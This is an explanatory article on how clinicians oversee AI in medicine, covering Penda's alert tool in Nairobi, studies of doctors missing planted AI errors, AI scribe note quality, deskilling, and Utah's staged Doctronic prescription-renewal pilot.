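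Yet officers shouldn't follow every piece of advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of the tool that gave advice only on request. Physicians found actively harmful advice in 115 records (7.8 per cent), and in 67 of those the advice ended up in the final record. In another 118, the tool helped to remove a risk that had been in the officer's own notes. Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe advice. At a true rate of 7.8 per cent, an audit of that size would almost certainly have found some, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm.

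### Fewer errors, but no measurable gain for patients

Neither the first study nor a later trial showed that Penda's patients got better faster. In the first, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said in a phone call eight days later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered the call.

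The later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and unresolved symptoms. ReachMD gives the failure rates as 2.2 per cent with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it, but WEMU reports a 23 per cent decrease in failures that was not statistically significant. Both could be correct if WEMU's figure comes from a model that adjusts for differences between officers or patients. Neither result shows that the tool prevented treatment failures.

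The trial also does not show that the tool is useless. Treatment failed in around 2 per cent of patients, or only about 200 people in the whole trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A panel of Kenyan family physicians again judged that officers with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans, and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe. Many primary care patients recover even if the clinician makes a mistake, so better decisions may help too few of them for a trial of this size to detect the benefit.

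### Comparing the designs by clinician minutes

No study has compared the three designs on the same patients, but we can roughly estimate how much they differ in clinician time. Suppose a clinic sees 30 patients a day and an ordinary consultation takes 20 minutes, for a total of 600 clinician minutes. An AI interview also takes 20 minutes. Based on the studies above, we assume that a review takes 60 per cent as long as a consultation and leads to a follow-up for one patient in 15, and that alerts add 3.4 minutes to a visit. Under live supervision, the patient still sees a doctor afterwards, as in Boston.

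| Design | Clinician minutes for 30 patients | Errors it can stop | Errors it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asynchronous review | about 400 | A wrong diagnosis or plan, before the patient receives it | Questions the AI never asked, and emergencies that can't wait for the review |
| Live supervision | about 1,200 | Dangerous remarks, distress and signs of an emergency | Plausible mistakes, and problems that only an examination or the medical record would reveal |
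| AI alerts to the clinician | about 700 | The clinician's own mistakes, if they show in the notes | Anything she doesn't write down, warnings she ignores, and bad advice from the AI |

Asynchronous review is the only one of the three that saves clinicians' time, which makes it attractive for problems that can wait, but it is dangerous in an emergency. If the woman with the burning pain is having a heart attack at nine in the evening, a doctor who opens her file at eight the next morning is too late. Taken literally, the ban on individual advice would prevent the software from telling her to call an ambulance. The service needs an exception for emergencies and a doctor on call. It also needs reviewers with enough time to read the transcript, because a doctor who reads only the note will probably miss whatever it left out.

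Live supervision costs twice as much as having no AI, so it makes sense mainly for the first patients of a new system, when nobody knows how it will fail. A cheaper version is already in use with Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over, according to Vedadi and colleagues. One doctor can presumably follow several conversations this way, but a patient may read a bad reply some minutes before the doctor does. Once a system has a good record, a hospital can consider asynchronous review, or the retrospective and sampling reviews that Utah has planned for its prescription pilots.

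Alerts suit clinics where clinicians work without senior support and write their notes during the visit, but they don't relieve a shortage of staff. At the median visit lengths in Nairobi, a clinician could see about 37 patients in eight hours without alerts and 29 with them. A full clinic has to decide whether better care for those 29 is worth turning eight people away, and trials so far haven't shown how many of the 29 would recover faster.

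## Testing whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

Asynchronous review saves doctors time, but it protects patients only if the doctors notice the AI's errors. A hospital can't tell whether they do from its approval log, so researchers have measured this by planting errors in the material that doctors review.

### Automation bias and what makes it worse

Automation bias predates language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of software that interprets heart tracings. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases and prescribed unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10 per cent.

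*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes two mammography experiments. In one, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

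Taib and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers as they read 60 examinations. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the AI's prompts and 39 per cent with them. A missing prompt can therefore mislead a reader, just as a wrong one can. Both studies used far more AI errors than a working system would produce, so they show that these errors can mislead radiologists but not how often this happens in practice.

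Doctors also follow bad advice from people. In another experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. So reminding reviewers that a machine wrote the draft may not help much.

Reviewers probably miss more errors when they are in a hurry or when the text is fluent. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that software that drafts visit notes can turn a doctor's question into something the patient reported, and the note will still read naturally. Reviewers may also be less alert when errors are rare. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argues that a doctor would stay alert if the software were wrong half the time, but is tempted to relax when it is right 95 per cent of the time. That is plausible, but most of the experiments used frequent errors, and reviewers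 still missed many of them.

### Patient messages with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

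- a misspelt medicine name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- general information about stomach viruses, in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five noticed the problem in the reply about the child. One physician corrected all four drafts. Yet 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

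Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited a faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that took edits as a sign of careful review would have judged those physicians careful.

The estimates are imprecise because the study had only 20 physicians, and five out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 9 to 49 per cent. No physicians answered the messages without an AI draft, so the study can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot or the child's condition on their own. It does show that a physician's approval is weak protection against these errors.

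### Faulty advice for physicians trained in AI

One remedy is to train doctors to question AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged, while the rest received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

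The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors did not affect scores in the three cases without them, they lowered scores in the other cases by about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the false advice may be larger still, because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

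The physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case, so haste can't fully explain the result. The trial also doesn't show that training is useless, because, as Sánchez points out, every physician had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done even worse. And since both groups had AI advice, the trial can't show whether a mixture of good and bad advice is worse than none.

Some evidence suggests that doctors are more independent in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that tested for copying in physicians' notes. A statistical program could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. However, if the chatbot usually suggested what physicians would have written anyway, the notes would look similar even if physicians had copied from it.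 The comparison also doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

### Visit notes that nobody edits

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the visit note for the doctor to sign. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of their own drafts and found that 19 (5.3 per cent) contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. The most common fault was omission, found in 18 per cent of the drafts.

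The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 14.9 per cent of the notes untouched. If they left notes untouched regardless of content, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would enter the record unedited and with a serious error. The real number may be lower, because a serious error gives the physician a reason to edit.

A physician who leaves a draft note unchanged may still have read it. Two thirds of the drafts that physicians assessed received full marks, so many notes could have gone into the record as they were. Physicians' editing habits also vary widely, with one changing an average of 1.9 per cent of the words and another 69.3 per cent. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found a small group of clinicians who edit very little. A hospital can use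 such figures to decide whom to test, but not to conclude that someone is careless.

The 5.3 per cent may also be too low. The physicians found these errors by reading their own drafts, so the count leaves out anything they overlooked. A second person with a recording of the visit would probably find more.

Reviewers of visit notes have an advantage over the physicians in Biro's study because they were at the visit. This may help to explain why human checking worked much better with older speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of the technology, reports that checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with it from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Garbled words are also easier to spot than a fluent false statement. According to the same review, omissions are particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognise what isn't there.

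A missed error can spread after the doctor signs the note. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) point out that people and software copy, summarise and code signed notes, which other AI tools then read. If a note wrongly lists diabetes, the next doctor may see the diagnosis in three places and have little reason to doubt it.

### Whether skills fade

Reviewers need their own judgement to compare with the AI's, so oversight would weaken if they lost their skill while the AI did the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill in colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma,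 a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

The study compared two periods, so differences in patients or season could explain part of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial that followed endoscopists for longer, found no such loss. Its 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in total. Experienced endoscopists found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. For inexperienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, but most of that gain was gone in the final phase after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

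The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out some loss of skill. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall in detection rate of about five points. Using AI hadn't raised their detection rate either, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. On present evidence, fading skill is a risk that hospitals should measure, which requires recording how well their doctors perform before they start using AI.

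### How a reviewer can add as many errors as she removes

A reviewer must catch the AI's errors and leave its correct work alone. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 replies to patients and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors corrects 20 and leaves 30. If she also introduces errors into 2 per cent of the 950 correct drafts, for example by changing a correct dose to one she has misremembered, she adds 19. The replies then contain 49 errors, one fewer than before her review.

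A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the original errors leaves 5. If she spoils the same 19 drafts, 24 errors remain, less than half the number without a reviewer.

The result also depends on how good the AI is. The table assumes that each reviewer spoils 2 per cent of correct drafts.

| Wrong drafts per 1,000 before review | Errors left if she catches 40% | Errors left if she catches 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
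| 200 | 136 | 36 |
| 50 | 49 | 24 |
| 10 | 26 | 21 |

When only 10 drafts are wrong, even the excellent reviewer doubles the number of errors, because she has few errors to catch and many correct drafts to spoil. A reviewer reduces errors only if she corrects more drafts than she spoils. If 50 drafts are wrong and she catches 40 per cent of them, she must spoil less than about 2.1 per cent of the correct ones.

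The 2 per cent is an assumption, but reviewers do sometimes spoil good work, as the doctors did when they edited g-AMIE's diagnoses.

The example also shows why a hospital shouldn't judge reviewers by their agreement rate, the share of the AI's decisions that they endorse. The reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors changes 39 drafts, so her agreement rate is 96.1 per cent. Another reviewer could change 39 correct drafts and miss every error. She would have the same agreement rate but leave 89 errors.

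### When AI alone scores higher than a clinician with AI

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent.

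By the arithmetic above, a result like this is likely when the AI is usually right and the clinician can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Sánchez suggests that the type of task matters. A physician checking a diagnosis in a complicated case must redo much of the reasoning, whereas a radiologist can just look at a spot the AI has marked on a mammogram. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 participants, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their workload fell by 44 per cent. But the trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed.

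Goh's result doesn't justify removing the clinician, because someone had already examined the patients in those cases, chosen the relevant findings and written them down. Without a clinician, the AI would have to collect that information itself, and g-AMIE missed many of the warning signs in its interviews. The physicians in Goh's trial also weren't reviewing the AI's answers; they could consult a chatbot as they liked, which is quite different from approving a draft before it reaches a patient.

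Later trials have been more favourable to pairing physicians with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians are trained to use AI or when it is built into a collaborative routine.

A simple count also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose 5 of the 50 wrong drafts could kill somebody, and the first reviewer catches 4 of them. If none of the 19 drafts she spoils is dangerous, the total number of errors falls only from 50 to 49, but the number of potentially fatal ones falls from 5 to 1. A hospital can't assume she will catch the worst errors, though, because in Biro's study three quarters of the physicians missed the child with ketoacidosis.

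To justify removing the reviewer, a hospital would have to compare the AI alone with the AI plus reviewer on the same task, and weigh the errors by the harm they could do. It should also first try to help the reviewer catch more errors. In the example, raising her catch rate from 40 to 90 per cent prevents 25 more errors, while removing her adds one.

### Is the oversight only symbolic?

In a June 2026 Lancet Viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues give three reasons for calling human-in-the-loop oversight largely symbolic, and the evidence supports some of them more strongly than others.

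Their claim that clinicians can't seriously question an algorithm's output fits the studies of messages and mammograms well. But a physician who catches a third of the errors still protects some patients, and checking speech-recognition notes removed most of the significant errors. "Symbolic" is therefore too strong a description of oversight in general, though it may be accurate for a department where reviewers have a minute per case. The argument is most persuasive for poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads. Abulibdeh and colleagues think oversight that requires a constantly available human is unrealistic there, and possibly dangerous. Penda's clinics in Nairobi avoid the problem by having the AI check the clinician instead.

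A well-documented example of AI spreading inequity on a large scale is an algorithm, examined by Obermeyer and colleagues, that selected patients for extra care using past spending as a measure of illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. According to Sánchez, using a direct measure of illness in a simulation raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This is a good reason to have someone analyse results across patients as well, but individual review is still useful because a statistical analysis won't find the wrong dose in a particular message.

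It is harder to test the Viewpoint's claim that a single reviewer may miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. If 20 of 1,000 patients belong to such a group and the AI's error rate is 10 per cent for them and 5 per cent for everyone else, the reviewer would see about two errors among those 20 patients, compared with one at the 5 per cent rate. No reviewer, whatever their background, could recognise a pattern from one extra error, so the hospital would have to pool cases over years or with other hospitals. Data from reviewers may not settle the matter either. The physicians at Davis reported bias in only 4 of 356 drafts, but they are the kind of reviewers whose judgement the Viewpoint questions.

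The Viewpoint proposes treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and making institutions liable. A discussion would take more of the clinician's time, which she lacks, according to the article. Communities could suspend a harmful system without relying on her, but only if they receive results for each patient group.

### Planting errors and judging first

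A hospital can test its own reviewers much as Biro and colleagues did, by mixing drafts with known errors into the ordinary queue. The software must stop these drafts from reaching patients even if the reviewer approves them. The planted errors should include omissions and missed emergencies, because a reviewer who is good at finding misspelt medicines may still miss what a draft left out. The hospital also needs a colleague to compare some of the reviewer's edited drafts with the originals, without knowing which version came from the AI, to check whether her edits made any drafts worse.

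Individual scores will be rough. A reviewer who catches 8 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 40 per cent, but their true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent. If ten reviewers together catch 80 of 200, the range for the group narrows to roughly 33 to 47 per cent. The test is therefore safer to use for redesigning the review than for ranking staff.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Neither Biro nor Qazi tested this, since they used planted errors only to measure physicians' performance. But reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases.

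Another remedy is to have the clinician form her own opinion before she sees the AI's. Mammography readers found 71 per cent of the missed cancers on their own and 39 per cent with the AI, which suggests that this could help. But Sánchez lists it among proposals whose effect on diagnosis nobody has evaluated, and it would take up much of the time the AI saves. A quicker version for patient messages would have the doctor decide, before opening the draft, whether the patient needs attention that day. That would direct her to the blood clot and the sick child, although it wouldn't help with the misspelt medicine.

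### Highlighting doubtful answers and limiting the load

Better evidence supports highlighting uncertain answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and traffic-light colour based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

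The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped. The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error. If they all make the same mistake, the reviewer sees a wrong answer with a green light and may check it even less. A hospital should therefore count how many of its planted errors get a green light before it shows the colours to anyone.

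Limits on volume make sense, but the evidence doesn't support a particular number. A hospital can start by producing fewer useless drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined a New York health system where software drafted replies to every message, including the 80 per cent that received no response. Staff used 19.4 per cent of the drafts, and the rest gave them more to read. Faulty drafts can also take up doctors' time, according to the title of Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

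The hospital can then base the limit on measured times. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, so 20 notes would take an hour and a half. The hospital can also use planted errors to adjust the limit. If reviewers catch half of the errors planted in the first hour but only a quarter of those planted in the third, the session is too long.

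### Lessons from aviation

Pilots have dealt with similar problems for decades. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues describe the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco. The pilots relied on automatic controls to maintain speed but didn't realise they had set them incorrectly, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. The crew assumed nothing was wrong, like a doctor who sees no warning on her screen.

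Airlines try to prevent this partly by encouraging pilots to fly manually when the weather is good and the workload is low. The European Union also requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Pilots compare fuel, altitude and remaining time with the flight plan at regular intervals, which forces them to look at the instruments. If they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step or switch it off.

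Ong and colleagues propose similar measures for medicine: a minimum amount of work without AI, simulations in which the AI fails, and unannounced breaks from the AI to see whether staff can manage. They note that the British screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests its human graders regularly. These proposals come from clinicians and aviation experts, and would be expensive. If a hospital gave 200 doctors the 16 hours a year that European pilots get, it would lose 3,200 hours of their time, or nearly two full-time posts.

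The comparison also has limits. An airline can certify automatic landing for a maximum crosswind and forbid pilots to use it in stronger winds. Ong and colleagues say it is still an open question whether engineers can give language models such clear boundaries. A doctor reviewing a fluent message may have no equivalent of a wind reading to show that the AI is outside its range. Unaided practice is easier to transfer to medicine. An endoscopy unit could do one list a week without AI and compare the detection rate with the rate before it introduced the AI.

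### When the clinician and the AI disagree

A reviewer who thinks the AI has made an error needs to know what to do next. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) examine three possible rules: follow the AI, let the clinician overrule it, or ask another clinician. They test the rules on a hypothetical 75-year-old who has a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding from the gut and chronic kidney disease. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment.

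A doctor who follows the AI could ignore what the patient has said, including a fear of bleeding based on earlier experience with blood thinners, while a doctor who overrules it could discard what the software found by comparing similar patients. Asking a second doctor may only add another opinion, because guidelines don't settle whether such small clots need treatment in people who bleed easily. Pozzi and colleagues argue that clinicians should first establish what kind of disagreement they have, and that both sides may be partly right.

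A hospital could adopt a short procedure for when a doctor and the AI disagree. The doctor first checks whether she and the AI had the same information, since a missing test result or an unrecorded bleed may explain the disagreement. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether a scan shows a clot, a second specialist reads the scan without seeing either answer. If they agree on the facts but weigh the risks differently, the doctor discusses the options with the patient. In an emergency, she takes the action that would be safest if she were wrong and settles the disagreement afterwards. Finally, she records why she accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation, giving a reason beyond the fact that the AI made it.

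A second opinion on the drafts where the reviewer and the AI disagree can correct only some errors. In the earlier example with 50 wrong drafts, the reviewer who catches 40 per cent of them corrects 20 and spoils 19 drafts that were right, so she disagrees with the AI on 39. If a second doctor settled all 39 correctly, the number of remaining errors would fall from 49 to 30. The second doctor would never see those 30, because they are in drafts that the reviewer approved. To look for them, the hospital could also send the second doctor a random 100 of the 961 approved drafts, which would be expected to contain about three errors.

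## Withdrawing case-by-case review in stages: Utah's prescription pilots

If a doctor's review finds few errors, or adds as many as it removes, a hospital may want to check fewer cases. Ending all review at once would be risky because nobody would notice if the software turned out to be worse than it looked. Utah lets companies withdraw review in stages, from approving every action before it is taken to reviewing only a sample. Of Utah's pilots, Doctronic's prescription renewal service has the fullest public record.

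### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state suspends certain rules for a company for a limited time and on agreed conditions. The Utah Code (2024) allows the state to sign agreements that let companies use AI despite laws or rules that might otherwise prevent it. The state's AI office and licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025.

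The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's software to authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents. The licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice or to discipline a clinician merely because her name appears as the prescriber on a renewal that the software handled. A doctor's name on the prescription therefore doesn't prove that she has read the case. Patients keep their right to sue, and either side can end the agreement at any time. The state can't waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

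The original list of about 190 drugs included blood-pressure tablets, statins, inhalers, antidepressants and birth control. It left out controlled substances and injectables, but included some drugs with a narrow margin for error, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache medicines.

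### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Patients verify their identity through an outside service and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and queries Surescripts, a prescription-records network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.

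Otherwise, it asks why he takes the medicine, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It checks his other medicines for interactions and asks whether he has had the blood tests the drug requires. It then applies clinical guidelines to decide whether to recommend a renewal.

The agreement provides for escalation if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the patient's condition suggests a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

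Once doctors stop approving each renewal, the pharmacist becomes the last human who could block one. But according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible. It would therefore be unwise to expect them to check these renewals more thoroughly than any others.

The Surescripts query might have helped the man whose cardiologist had added spironolactone to his lisinopril. If he collected the spironolactone from a pharmacy and the software checks all his prescriptions, it could find the interaction even though he didn't mention the new drug. But it would still have no potassium result.

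### Three phases, starting with a doctor's approval

Many reports gave the impression that Utah had removed doctors from the start. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* described renewals "without human oversight", and *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) also said they took place without a doctor. Becker's wrote "without physician involvement", though the same article mentions doctors reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

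These reports describe what the agreement may eventually permit. It sets out three phases:

- In Phase One, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In Phase Two, the software sends renewals directly, and physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
- In Phase Three, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

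About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* placed the pilot in Phase One, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* still placed it there after seven months, and that is the latest confirmed phase. The agreement's first term runs to October 2026, and Doctronic can continue after that only if the office extends it.

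The office has also made it harder to leave Phase One. Doctronic must now complete 250 prescriptions within a medication group before that group can advance, and the office must approve the move. Under the agreement, doctors review every case in Phase Two, although Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a 10 per cent sample.

### The first five months

Utah's commerce department published results for the first five months in a data sheet. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

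Fierce Healthcare also reports that a second physician reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. At least one of the two physicians found the decision appropriate in 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows.

| Software's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second was satisfied | 43 |
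| Renew | Neither doctor was satisfied | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed that the case needed escalation | 193 |
| Escalate | Doctor thought the software was too cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that satisfied neither doctor matter most for the later phases. In Phase Two, all 22 would reach the pharmacy before a doctor saw them. In Phase Three, doctors would see one or two of them, also after they reached the pharmacy. That may be tolerable if the only problem is an overdue blood test in a healthy patient. In the pilot's early months, Doctronic classed its disagreements with doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.

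The 97 per cent figure is biased in the software's favour. The second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If a second doctor had read the 655 approved renewals and questioned 5 per cent of them, both doctors would have approved only about 622 of the 720, or 86 per cent.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, but the state has since started an independent review. Neither news report gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. An agreement rate of 91 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 84 to 95 per cent if the sample were 100 recommended renewals, and about 89 to 93 per cent if it were 1,000.

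Before the pilot, Doctronic had told the state that its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases. The lower figure in the pilot shows that agreement on one task can be a poor predictor of agreement on another.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it escalated too cautiously. If it approved all 87 of those cases, the share of requests it recommends for renewal would rise from 72 to about 81 per cent. According to TechTarget, the state is not pushing for this to happen quickly.

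The office reported no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside security testers found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the office judged that existing safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because the patient may have new side effects, need a different dose or be taking another drug. Without that assessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

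The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely. Officials noted that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to study the results and help assess future proposals. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

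In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) and its Utah chapter wrote to the board to express their own concern. They urged it to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight.

The state's reply is reasonable for Phase One but doesn't address the later phases, when renewals will reach pharmacies without a doctor's approval. Even in Phase One, the reviewing doctor hasn't met the patient and relies on what the software has collected. A doctor who catches few errors in AI-drafted messages may not catch many in renewals either.

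The board's standard, however, is stricter than much ordinary practice. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) points out that clinicians covering for colleagues often approve queues of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can also supply an emergency refill, usually for up to 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. The dispute is partly about whether the software should match careful doctors or the service patients get now. The state could assess current service by having the same reviewers check a few hundred ordinary renewals from Utah clinics. If they questioned 15 per cent of those and only 9 per cent of Doctronic's, the case for suspension would look much weaker.

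### How much of the patient's record the software needs

Critics also object that Doctronic can decide without the patient's full health record. A prescription record lists the medicines a patient has received, but the health record may also contain blood tests, blood-pressure readings, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The memorandum acknowledges that this information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

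The office considered three options. It could forbid a renewal unless Doctronic obtained the record or the patient had a free telehealth appointment. It could require Doctronic to recommend both, while letting patients decline. Or it could leave the rules unchanged. It chose the second option, with Doctronic recording patients' reasons for declining.

The best argument for this choice is access. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them have no recent record to retrieve. A strict rule might shut out the patients who most need the service. The office also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. The pilot can prevent only some of those deaths, because many people stop taking a medicine for reasons unrelated to renewals.

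Two of the office's other arguments are weaker. It says the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, a drug for which the memorandum itself says kidney tests are relevant. The office also relies on the physician's approval of each renewal in Phase One, a safeguard the pilot is meant to remove.

As review decreases, a stricter rule could let Doctronic renew prescriptions without prior approval only for patients whose records it can read, while a doctor continues to approve renewals for everyone else. That would keep the service open to patients without records, though it would cost the company more.

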